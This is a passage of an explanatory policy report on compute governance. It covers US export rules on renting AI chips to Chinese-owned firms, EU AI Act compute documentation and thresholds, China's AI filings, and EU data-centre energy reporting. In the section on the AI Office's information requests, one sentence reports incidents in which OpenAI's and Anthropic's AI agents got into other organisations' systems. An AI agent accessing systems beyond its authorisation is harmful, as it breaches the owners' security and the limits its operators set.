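Firms hold most of this information themselves. US export regulations generally require them to keep their records for five years and produce them if BIS asks, so an official who suspects an operator can demand to see how it checked a customer. Otherwise, BIS learns about a customer mainly when somebody applies for a licence to serve it. An operator that concludes, rightly or wrongly, that its customer has no Chinese parent will see no need to apply.

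Chip factories abroad also have to check ownership. BIS presumes that the most advanced chips they make are controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise. The new rule gives them fewer ways to rebut that presumption if the chip's designer, or the designer's ultimate parent, is in a country to which exports need a licence. Without this restriction, a Chinese company that couldn't rent American chips might have an Asian factory make chips to its own design.

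### The reports for five countries

BIS says that Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil present a higher-than-normal risk that chips sold to a buyer there will be diverted to somebody else. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to this list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States don't need this licence, provided BIS receives reports. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). According to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an article for investors, the reporting provision is section 743.10 of the export regulations, and the first monthly cycle began on 1 December 2026.

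Whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must report it. If a server manufacturer ships machines to an American cloud company's site in Malaysia, the manufacturer must report the shipment. If the cloud company ships its own machines there from another country, the cloud company must report it. To use these reports for enforcement, officials must be able to match each delivery to a recipient, a site and a type of chip. They could then compare the deliveries with the manufacturer's sales records or inspect the site.

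The exemption removes only the licence requirement for the five countries. In the table's third row, the American company could bring its 1,000 H100s into Malaysia without a licence if they were for the Irish insurer, but it needs a licence to rent them all to the firm with a Chinese parent, as it would in Ireland.

Gayed thinks the exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over foreign competitors. A Malaysian provider has to wait for a licence to equip a data centre in its own country, while Amazon or Microsoft can go ahead once it has met the reporting requirements. BIS may trust American companies more because it can investigate and punish the parent company in the United States. But a Singaporean provider with an honest record and no Chinese customers has reason to consider the exemption unfair.

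The rule is narrower than the one it replaces, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. That earlier rule would have required licences worldwide, sorted countries into three tiers and capped the computing power that more than 120 of them could import. It would also have controlled exports of the weights of some AI models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the earlier rule, and has now formally rescinded most of it.

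### The government's reasons

BIS says the rule brings remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. A Chinese developer benefits about as much from a chip in Kuala Lumpur as from one in Shanghai, so a control that covers only delivery is fairly easy to get around. BIS argues that companies could use the computing power to build models that help with weapons, cyber-espionage, sabotage or disinformation. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, said that China had exploited such loopholes for years.

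This is a good argument for treating renting and buying alike, but it doesn't show where the threshold should be. It also offers little support for the separate licence requirement in five countries, which applies even when the customer is an Irish insurer. BIS justifies that requirement by citing the risk of diversion. Bureaucracy Times objects that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence of this risk and doesn't establish how much of the problem BIS could have solved by enforcing existing controls better.

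The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work on the rule and wrote its text, according to the BIS (2026) press release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The government also used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual round of public comment before issuing the rule. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies. Advance notice would have given Chinese companies time to sign long rental contracts, but public comments might have cleared up some of the definitions.

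### Aggregation, past deployments and enforcement

Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up computing as key issues for public comment. It is unclear whether different customers' computing should be combined, because BIS's introduction to the rule refers in some places to computing for "an entity" and in others to computing for "companies". If three unrelated Chinese-owned firms each rent 300 H100s in the same building, each has about 4.7 million TPP and together they have 14.2 million. Combining their computing would require many ordinary data centres to apply for licences, but if it were counted separately, a parent company could spread its rentals over several subsidiaries unless operators had to group customers by ultimate parent.

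The dispute over past conduct is partly about what the older rules meant. Morrison Foerster says some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier deployments for Chinese customers are contestable. Operators can cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions, which they presumably relied on when they signed their contracts. BIS also said in its May 2026 guidance that, until further notice, "bona fide operators of data centers" need not stop using their chips because of the guidance (quoted in Holland & Knight, 2026). The guidance concerned chips shipped to Chinese-owned companies and did not define a bona fide operator, so it is only indirect support for an operator that rents to Chinese customers. Requiring a licence for service after February 2027 seems easier to defend than declaring service in 2025 unlawful.

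Enforcement may be the rule's weakest point. The worldwide requirement covers every data centre that uses American AI chips, and BIS has to find the ones that should have applied for a licence and didn't. Bureaucracy Times links this problem to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over possible violations of chip controls. Johnson cites reports that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange $12 billion in chip deals with Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. The rule does not mention the company. If the suspicions are correct, the chips moved despite an existing licence requirement, and another requirement would help only if somebody checked where the chips were.

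Part of BIS's answer is to pressure foreign governments. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the US export system. It can also add foreign companies that take part in evasion to the Entity List, which restricts their access to American goods. These threats give governments such as Malaysia's a reason to do some of the checking themselves.

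## Compute and hardware details in model filings: the EU AI Act and China

American officials have mostly tried to trace AI through hardware, by asking who owns a cluster or rents its chips. The EU's AI Act focuses on the model and requires developers to keep a file on each general-purpose AI model they put on the market. The computing that went into the model is one of many entries in that file, along with its training data, design and intended uses. China also requires a filing for many AI services, but it is less clear whether companies have to describe their hardware in it.

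The EU has separate lists for general-purpose AI models and high-risk AI systems. General-purpose models can do many different tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. High-risk systems are used for sensitive purposes such as recruitment or credit scoring.

### The two annexes

For general-purpose models, Annex XI requires the file to include "the computational resources used to train the model", such as the number of operations, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The file must also give the training time, other relevant details of the training, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. A developer that doesn't know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources used. The energy figure then can't be used to check the compute figure, because any error in the compute figure carries over to it.

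The annex does not specifically require the number of chips, the name of the cloud provider, the storage capacity or the location of the data centre. Officials could argue that some of these are "other relevant details". Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the file, unless the Act classes the model as posing systemic risk.

For high-risk systems, the technical documentation listed in the European Commission's *Annex IV* must describe the hardware on which the system is meant to run, the versions of relevant software, and the computing resources used to develop, train, test and validate the system. It need not give the number of computing operations.

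The insurer's claims reader would probably not count as high-risk, but a system that sets individual prices for health insurance would. If the insurer trained such a system on its 256 H100s and ran it on eight of them, the file would have to cover both training and use, though "a GPU cluster rented from a cloud company" might be enough to describe the training stage. The insurer would keep the file itself and hand it to a national authority on request.

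Nobody has to have such a file yet. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms. For high-risk AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, the rules apply from 2 August 2028.

### The Model Documentation Form

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Most large developers meet them by following a voluntary Code of Practice, whose signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Other developers may comply in other ways.

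Signatories fill in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which turns Annex XI's general wording into specific fields. Each field is marked for one or more of three audiences: the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models), national authorities, and downstream companies that build the model into their own systems.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream companies |
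|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | calendar days, and chip-days for each type of chip | one of four ranges | nothing |
| Training compute | two significant figures | order of magnitude | nothing |
| Energy used for training | two significant figures | two significant figures | nothing |
| Compute for a sample inference task | two significant figures | two significant figures | nothing |
| Number of parameters | two significant figures | one of eight ranges | one of eight ranges |
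| Hardware needed to run the model | nothing | nothing | short description |

Developers give downstream companies their part of the documentation without waiting for a request. Authorities receive information only when the AI Office asks for it, either on its own initiative or on behalf of a national authority. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only the items strictly necessary for the task, so an official could not collect every developer's form out of general interest in the size of Europe's training runs.

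According to AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories update the form when the model changes and keep the old versions until ten years after the model's release, so the information should at least still exist when somebody asks for it.

The form has no field for the cloud provider, the data centre's owner or location, storage capacity or the MLOps platform. If a developer cannot estimate its energy use because its compute provider, such as a cloud company, has withheld critical information, the developer may enter "N/A" but must explain what kind of information is missing.

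### What the AI Office could work out

The most informative unit on the form is the chip-day, which is one chip running for one day. The sample answers beside the fields give a training time of 90 days, 400,000 Nvidia A100 days and 200,000 H100 days. These figures only illustrate the format, but they show how an official might use a real set.

Dividing by 90 gives an average of about 4,400 A100s and 2,200 H100s. At their peak 16-bit speeds, those chip-days could supply at most 2.8 × 10^25 operations. The sample answer for training compute is 2.4 × 10^25, which would require 86% utilisation, about twice what large training runs usually achieve. The H100s alone, drawing 700 watts each, would have used about 3,400 megawatt-hours, but the sample answer for energy is 100 megawatt-hours. If a developer filed these numbers for one model, the AI Office would have good reason to ask where they came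 from.

The check is rough because developers may round chip-days to one significant figure, so an entry of 200,000 could mean anything from 150,000 to 250,000. National authorities can't do the check because their version omits chip-days and gives compute only to the nearest power of ten.

Regulators can use the inference entry to estimate how many parameters a model uses for each token. The developer picks a task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, and reports the operations it took and the hardware used. If that task took 6 × 10^15 operations, each token took 6 × 10^10. At two operations per parameter, the model uses about 30 billion parameters for each token. If the developer reports a total of a trillion parameters on the same form, the model is almost certainly a mixture of experts. The entry does not show how much inference the developer runs for its customers.

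### The presumption above 10^25 operations

Developers have to send the Commission only one compute figure without being asked. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. It then classes the model as one with systemic risk, and the developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

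This threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order. At $1.80 per chip per hour and 40% utilisation, renting H100s for a run of 10^25 operations would cost about $12.6 million, so a well-funded start-up could exceed it. The insurer's 256 chips would still take about three years to do the same run. Whether compute is a good guide to risk is disputed, and the Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy". The Commission can change the threshold and can also designate a model below it.

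The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the duty to notify works. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Developers should estimate a model's total compute before its main training run begins, because they have to reserve the machines in advance. If the estimate is above 10^25, they must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks. A company that settled on such a plan on 1 March 2027 would have until 15 March, even if training did not start until the summer.

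A developer whose estimate is below the 10^25 threshold has to keep tracking the total. Suppose it expects to use 8.5 × 10^24 operations and later decides to add 20% more for reinforcement learning. The new total is 1.02 × 10^25, and the two-week notification period starts once the developer can reasonably foresee crossing the threshold.

The notification gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and describes how the developer calculated it. What the Commission learns about hardware therefore depends on the developer's method. Developers can work from the number and type of chips, in which case a proper description would probably reveal both, or from the size of the model and its training data, in which case the description need not mention chips.

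Developers can argue that their model is not among the most advanced and so should not be in the systemic-risk class. They must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast test results, and their duties continue while the Commission decides. Promising good safeguards is not a valid argument, because the Commission regards safeguards as managing the risk rather than removing it. These disputes will probably become more common, because more and more models will exceed the fixed 10^25 threshold while the standard for "most advanced" keeps rising.

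A much lower figure, 10^23 operations, helps decide whether a model is general-purpose. The model must also generate text, speech, images or video, and be able to do a wide range of tasks. The insurer could pass 10^23 operations in less than two weeks, but its model is not general-purpose if it can only read claims. The Commission gives a similar example of a model that is not general-purpose because it only transcribes speech.

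### Estimating compute by each method

The guidelines describe two methods for estimating training compute and let developers use either, or another that is accurate enough. For example, a developer might plan to train a model with 150 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens, and expect to use 4,000 H100s for 80 days at 40% utilisation.

The hardware-based method is the usual multiplication of chips, seconds, peak speed and utilisation:

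4,000 × 6.9 million × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

The architecture-based method counts the operations the model needs. For an ordinary "dense" language model, in which every token passes through all the parameters, the shortcut is the familiar six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 1.5 × 10^11 × 1.2 × 10^13 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

Both results are above the threshold, so the developer has to notify the Commission. In practice, the two methods' results can be much further apart.

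One of the Commission's own examples suggests that estimates based on hardware use can be too high. "Model H" has a billion parameters, and its developer reported 370,000 hours of H100 time. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission puts its training compute at 6.5 × 10^23 operations. The architecture-based shortcut would give the same answer only if the model had trained on about 108 trillion tokens, three times the highest figure for any other model in the examples. If it had trained on 36 trillion tokens, matching that highest figure, the two methods would agree only at about 16% utilisation. The chips were probably much less busy than the Commission assumed, or some of the hours went to other work.

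The shortcut also fails for mixture-of-experts models. It would give 9 × 10^25 operations, nine times the threshold, for a trillion-parameter model that needs only 2.7 × 10^24 because each token uses 30 billion parameters. The guidelines offer the shortcut only for some dense models. For other models, developers multiply the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, which gives the lower figure in this example.

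Estimates may be off by up to 30%. A developer could in good faith estimate 9 × 10^24 operations when the true figure was 1.17 × 10^25, and the Commission would receive no notification. Developers have to document their assumptions, so an official who later asked for the file could see how the mistake arose.

Every operation counts equally, whatever its precision, so a developer that trains at 8-bit precision should use the chip's 8-bit peak speed in the first formula. Using the 16-bit speed with the same utilisation would halve its estimate.

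### Which computing counts

As a general rule, developers count all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. That includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, so the EU's total covers more than the one Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024. The total also includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100.

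Developers may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and exploratory research that only taught their staff something. They may also leave out the training of separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning, and calculations that the chips repeat to save memory. This last exclusion can matter for the hardware-based method, because a utilisation figure taken from the chips may include the repeated calculations.

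Under the guidelines, the developer of a distilled model doesn't have to count the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose a teacher with 100 billion active parameters took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, then generates a trillion tokens of private training data, which takes another 2 × 10^23. Training a student with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, including these, takes 7.2 × 10^23. The student's total is 9.2 × 10^23, less than a tenth of the threshold, though much of its ability may come from a teacher trained with five times the threshold.

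A practical argument for this rule is that a developer using another company's model may not know how much compute went into it. But the rule makes the threshold easiest to avoid for companies that already have access to a very capable model.

### The first requests for information

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Since then it has also been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

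The AI Office sent its first formal requests, headed "Simple request for information", on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk also got questions about their additional duties. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

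In October, Virkkunen described the subjects as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report, links the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic to two incidents that summer in which their AI agents got into other organisations' systems. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. It is unclear whether these requests were part of the August round.

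None of these accounts mentions a question about compute, chips or data centres. The questions do not appear to be public, so some may have touched on infrastructure. Security questions are the most likely to have done so, because developers of models with systemic risk must protect the model's physical infrastructure as well as the model, as Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* points out. Officials who asked about guards and locks at a data centre would learn something about the site, but not how many chips are in it.

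Compute may not be urgent for the AI Office. A company that has already notified the Commission of a model above 10^25 operations gains nothing from disputing whether the figure was 3 × 10^25 or 4 × 10^25, and officials learn little from the difference. The figure matters most for companies just below the threshold, which have sent no notification. Checking those companies would take staff. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before enforcement began, little more than one for each company that received a request in August.

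### China's filing of generative AI services

Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, and those that build on a model already on file can complete a registration instead. By 28 February 2026, 796 services had completed the filing and 481 applications the registration, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. Companies get the filing form from the provincial regulator. There seems to be no official public copy, so it is unclear whether the form covers computing resources for training or inference. The materials listed in the Guangzhou government's guide include a safety assessment, data-labelling rules, blocked keywords and test questions, but nothing on compute. Peking University's internal form covers chips, but it is only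 weak evidence of what the regulator wants. Officials may learn something about chips from the safety assessment, since a February 2024 standard translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has a clause on the security of the hardware supply chain. Review seems to depend mainly on testing. Lawyers interviewed in 2024 by Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, said that companies give officials test accounts and may have to adjust a model over several rounds, and that the main concern is the content of its answers.

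### A file on a model and a report on a cluster

An authority can use a model filing to connect an amount of computing to the model it produced, because the same document gives the model's name, size, training data and intended uses. A cluster report of the kind BIS proposed in 2024 would have come from whoever held the machines, and a company that only rented them out might not have known which models its customers trained on them.

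The model file also works better when training is spread out. If a developer trains one model at ten sites, or rents from two cloud companies, the EU counts the total compute. The developer doesn't have to decide whether the sites form one cluster, and no single provider's share has to reach a threshold.

The developer adds up its own figures, and the filing leaves out the facts an outsider would need to check them. An official who reads "200,000 H100 days" does not know whether the chips were in Ireland or Texas, or which company to ask for the billing records. An export-control officer would find almost nothing useful in the filing. Operators of large data centres in the EU report their energy use separately, but those reports cover buildings and don't show which model was trained in them.

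The largest gap is computing that is not used for a model on the EU market. Suppose a developer has 20,000 H100s for a year, or 7.3 million chip-days, and the files on its two released models account for 2.2 million. The other 5.1 million may have gone to experiments and customers, but at 40% utilisation they could also have been used to train an unreleased model with 1.7 × 10^26 operations, seventeen times the EU threshold. The developer might argue that it did not have to report this model, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

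A cluster report would show the 20,000 chips but not how the developer divided them. With both documents, an authority could subtract one figure from the other and ask about the remainder. The EU could make that comparison easier by adding a field to the Model Documentation Form for each cloud provider's name and each cluster's site. Developers know these details and could enter them within minutes.

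## Energy, storage and ownership reports from data centres

The EU collects the locations and owners of data centres under energy law, though its AI model files omit these details. The Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, requires annual reports on every large data centre, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) specifies their contents. The reports are meant to show how much energy and water the buildings use, so the same duty applies whether a site trains AI models, stores hospital scans or hosts websites.

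### Who reports, and on what

The reporting duty begins at an installed IT power demand of 500 kilowatts, which is the combined nominal power of the servers, storage and network equipment, excluding cooling. About 710 H100s, at 700 watts each, would reach the threshold by themselves. That is close to the roughly 760 at which the new US export rule starts to restrict service to Chinese-owned companies, and far below the 101,000 in the cluster rule that BIS proposed in 2024. The insurer's 256 chips draw only about 180 kilowatts, but in a large commercial data centre, the other tenants' machines will bring the building over the threshold.

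Operators report by 15 May each year on the previous calendar year, though the first deadline was 15 September 2024. A data centre that opened in January 2026 therefore doesn't have to appear in the European database until May 2027, by which time a tenant could have finished several training runs. Operators file a separate report for each data centre, even when several share a campus. The reports have no field for whether sites work together, so if a developer trained one model across ten sites, officials would receive ten apparently unrelated reports.

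| Item | What the operator reports | What the EU publishes under the 2024 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | names and contact details of the owner and operator | nothing |
| Location | code of the municipality or similar local unit | number of data centres per country |
| Installed IT power | kilowatts, averaged over the year | national and EU totals |
| Energy | total use, and use by IT equipment | national and EU totals of all energy used |
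| Water | total and drinking water | national and EU totals of all water used |
| Server capacity | sum of benchmark scores | nothing |
| Storage capacity | petabytes | nothing |
| Data traffic | exabytes in and out, and the capacity of the connections | nothing |

Operators also report floor area, renewable energy, reused heat, cooling temperatures and types of refrigerant. The EU publishes averages for a few efficiency ratios, such as power usage effectiveness (PUE), and breaks them down by type and size of data centre if a category contains at least three centres.

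The ownership field covers the data centre's owner and operator, but not their ultimate parent companies or the machines inside. For the building near Dublin that the insurer uses, the report would list the property company and the company that manages the site. If the manager only sells space and power to tenants, the report would omit both the cloud provider that owns the chips and the insurer that rents them.

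The Commission can see every report, while national governments can see only those from their own territory. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so it might be able to get the reports from the energy department and compare them with its model files. The regulation doesn't provide for this, and the two sets of documents share no identifier for a developer or a cluster.

### How operators measure storage and servers

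The directive mentions the "amount of data stored and processed" in a data centre, as Inside Energy and Environment's *New sustainability reporting requirements for data centers in the EU* (2024) notes. The Commission turned this into two measures of capacity. These are easier to count but reveal less, because an operator reports the same storage whether its disks are nearly empty or full.

Storage capacity is the sum of the raw capacities that manufacturers declare for the disks and solid-state drives in the storage equipment. Raw capacity overstates how much distinct data a site can hold, because operators usually keep spare copies. With three copies of every file, 300 petabytes of disks hold 100 petabytes of distinct data. Raw capacity is also too coarse a measure to reveal a training project, since the text and saved state for a trillion-parameter model can fit in 74 terabytes.

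For servers, operators add up scores from SERT, a benchmark that runs standard tasks on a server's processor, memory and storage. Manufacturers publish these scores under EU product rules. If there is no score for a configuration, the operator can estimate one in several ways, including from a table of part numbers for CPUs, the general-purpose processors that every server has. None of the methods mentions accelerators. Two servers with the same CPUs could therefore get much the same score even if one also contained eight H100 accelerators.

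No other field identifies accelerators or AI work. A data centre can be "enterprise" (run by a company for its own needs), "colocation" (tenants bring their own machines) or "co-hosting" (customers use the operator's machines), and any of the three could be full of GPUs.

Both capacity figures can also be incomplete. Operators only have to include equipment installed since the regulation took effect on 6 June 2024, so a cluster of H100s from 2023 may be missing. *Energy Efficiency Directive*, from the trade association EUDCA, explains that colocation operators have a further problem because they neither own their tenants' equipment nor have access to it. They may collect the figures from tenants anonymously, so even the operator might not know which tenant had the servers. They have to state what percentage of the floor area their answer covers.

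### Two data centres with the same energy use and storage

Suppose two sites each have 20 megawatts of IT equipment and 200 petabytes of storage. Site A trains a language model on 14,000 H100s, allowing 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server and network. Site B uses 25,000 ordinary servers to store, convert and stream video to an average of 400,000 viewers at five megabits per second. If the servers at both sites have similar CPUs, each gets about the same score, so one server's score can be the unit of server capacity.

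| Field | Site A (training) | Site B (video) |
|---|---|---|
| Installed IT power | 20 megawatts | 20 megawatts |
| Energy used by IT equipment | 140 gigawatt-hours | 140 gigawatt-hours |
| Total energy | 168 gigawatt-hours | 168 gigawatt-hours |
| Storage capacity | 200 petabytes | 200 petabytes |
| Incoming data | 0.02 exabytes | 0.1 exabytes |
| Outgoing data | 0.003 exabytes | 7.9 exabytes |
| Server capacity, in servers' scores | 1,750 | 25,000 |
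| Computer room area | 1,300 square metres | 3,800 square metres |

The two sites differ most clearly in how much data they send out. Site B sends its viewers 250 gigabytes a second, or 7.9 exabytes a year. Site A might send out little more than backups, and 200 saved states of 14 terabytes each total 0.003 exabytes. From these figures, an official could rule out video streaming at site A but could not conclude that it was training a model. It could instead be forecasting the weather or serving a chatbot. Text takes up so little space that a chatbot producing ten million tokens a second, at four bytes per token, would send out only about 0.0013 exabytes a year.

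Site A has eight accelerators in each server, so it needs far fewer servers than site B to use 20 megawatts, and its server capacity score is a fourteenth of site B's. A low score relative to a site's power is therefore a hint that something other than CPUs is using the electricity. But the score would also be low if most of the servers predated June 2024 and the operator had left them out. The comparison would also be misleading for a site that grew quickly, because operators report average power over the year but server capacity on 31 December.

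Floor area can also help indicate whether a site houses AI accelerators. Accelerator servers use a lot of power in a small space, so site A has about 15 kilowatts per square metre and site B about five. This measure is not conclusive, because some scientific supercomputers are just as dense and an operator with cheap land could spread its accelerator racks out.

If site A ran its chips at 40% utilisation all year, it could perform 1.7 × 10^26 operations, seventeen times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. An official could not calculate this from the energy report without first guessing that the site had H100s. Analysts can use more detailed electricity data to look for undeclared chips, but an annual total does not show when the machines were busy.

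### What the first rounds produced

Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* reports that many operators lacked sufficient or accurate data in the first round. The Green Web Foundation's *An April update on the first EED day in Europe* found, from preliminary figures, low participation in the countries that had reported and no reports from many others, including some in key regions. These gaps matter more to an AI regulator than to a statistician, who can estimate a national total from a sample, because a missing data centre might be the one with the largest cluster.

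When operators answered, their entries in the basic energy fields were fairly good. According to the Green Web Foundation, all the entries for renewable energy and backup generators were realistic, as were 92% of those for energy used by IT equipment. But realistic entries can still be wrong. A simple check would catch an operator that reported more energy use for its IT equipment than for the whole building, but not one that reported 120 gigawatt-hours when it had used 140.

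These doubts remained after the second round in 2025. The Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) says that confidentiality concerns compromised that round, and that the Netherlands was the first member state to publish its data.

Ireland, where the insurer's chips are, has had particular trouble. The Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'* (October 2025) describes its problems collecting the data. In spring 2026 The Journal, an Irish news site, reported that the government had still not put the directive into national law and would probably miss the May deadline too. The responsible department said the drafting was at an advanced stage.

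The public can see the national and EU totals on an online dashboard, according to the European Commission's *Energy performance data centres*. The list of published items doesn't include server or storage capacity, even as totals, so outsiders can't find out how much storage Europe's data centres have reported or how much of it belongs to any one company.

### The label and other changes in 2026

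In March 2026 the European Commission circulated a draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), that would give every reporting data centre a public label graded from A to G for energy and water efficiency. The draft would also delete all the data traffic fields. The Commission says that the label does not use them and that parts of the industry had difficulty reporting them. Deleting them would remove the clearest difference between the reports from sites A and B, leaving officials with the server scores and the floor area.

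The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026) would also make reported locations less precise. Operators would give the code of a statistical region, which typically has several hundred thousand inhabitants, instead of the code of the local unit. This would be even less useful to grid planners, who need to know the substation. Data centres that work exclusively for defence and civil protection would be exempt from reporting.

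The draft does more to ensure accuracy. The database would warn operators about illogical entries, and national authorities would have until 15 August each year to check the reports from their territory. Operators would also state whether an outside body had certified their procedures, though certification would be optional. The 2024 regulation already requires them to keep records of their measuring devices for at least ten years, which an inspector could examine.

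A dispute over nuclear power then led the Commission to postpone the label's presentation in June (Giordano and Pollet, 2026, *EU delays data center sustainability label after heavy criticism*). A revised draft in July added nuclear energy to the label as a separate item. The law firm Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) lists the main changes in that draft, which do not include restoring the traffic fields.

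The European Commission published the final text, *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), on 21 September. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then had two months to examine it (The Brussels Times, *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges*, 2026). That period ran until about 21 November, unless either asked for more time. If neither objected, the first labels are due by 15 August 2027.

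By the end of 2028, the Commission must review the scheme and consider partial auditing and measures of how efficiently the IT equipment itself works. These measures would be an opportunity to add accelerators. A separate proposal for minimum efficiency standards is planned for the second quarter of 2027, and the consultation on it closes on 14 December 2026, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026).

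The March version of the label shows the data centre's name, operator, region and size category, but not its owner, energy use, servers or storage. Sites A and B both have a PUE of 1.2, so both would be in energy class B. Both would also be in the "very large" size category, which covers everything above 10 megawatts. The labels would still give the EU its first public directory of larger data centres and their operators.

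### American efforts

The United States has no comparable federal reporting requirement in force. Senator Warner's proposed Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, S.5054, would apply from 25 megawatts, fifty times the European threshold. At 700 watts per chip, a data centre could hold more than 35,000 H100s before the chips alone reached that level. Sites A and B each average about 19 megawatts including cooling, so they would probably not have to report.

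The bill's yearly public reports on electricity and water would make it more open than the EU scheme, but the bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

The Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, has also been working on a statistical survey of data centres. Such surveys are mainly useful for estimating demand across a state or region. They can work reasonably well even if some operators don't answer, but they aren't designed for regulators to find out what a particular company is doing in a particular building.

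### The dispute over secrecy

The directive requires member states to make data centres publish their information, except where the law protects trade and business secrets. The 2024 regulation, however, treats everything in the database about an individual data centre as confidential commercial information.

In January 2024, DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, called for "additional safeguards" for figures such as floor area, installed power, traffic and stored data. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, report that Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE then secured the confidentiality clause. The final text differs from the industry's proposal by only a couple of words, according to the Irish Examiner's *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to hide environmental toll*. Microsoft told The Journal that it supports greater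 transparency "while protecting confidential business information".

Some of the figures do have commercial value. A competitor could use site A's installed power and annual energy use to calculate that the site's equipment ran at about 80% of nominal power. A figure of 40% might mean the operator had a lot of unused capacity and would have to cut prices. If a colocation building has a single tenant, its server and storage figures describe that tenant's business, and the tenant may have chosen the building partly for confidentiality. A public file of this kind would also help attackers identify the most important sites.

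These arguments are much weaker for water use or floor area. Anyone can measure a building's outline on a satellite image, and a rival would probably gain little from knowing how much drinking water the building used last year. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* objects that the regulation appears to contradict the directive it is supposed to implement. The Commission can partly answer this by citing the directive's exception for business secrets, but applying such an exception normally means deciding which facts are secret, and the regulation doesn't do that.

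Reporters tested the clause for Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026) by filing freedom of information requests in all 27 member states for the full set of indicators and asking the Commission for a sample. They describe the response as "stonewalling". The March draft kept the clause for everything except the contents of the label. Investigate Europe's *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* reports that in May some members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to drop the clause, arguing that it failed to balance commercial confidentiality against the public interest.

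The label does not satisfy the critics, because efficiency ratios do not show total consumption. A data centre whose machines draw 100 megawatts at a PUE of 1.1 gets an A and uses about 960 gigawatt-hours a year, while one whose machines draw 1 megawatt at a PUE of 2 gets a G and uses about 18 gigawatt-hours. People who live nearby share their grid and water supply with the data centre, so they would learn more from the totals. In *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026), Lighthouse Reports argues that withholding the totals breaches an international treaty on access to environmental information, and says it is taking the matter to the committee that oversees the treaty.

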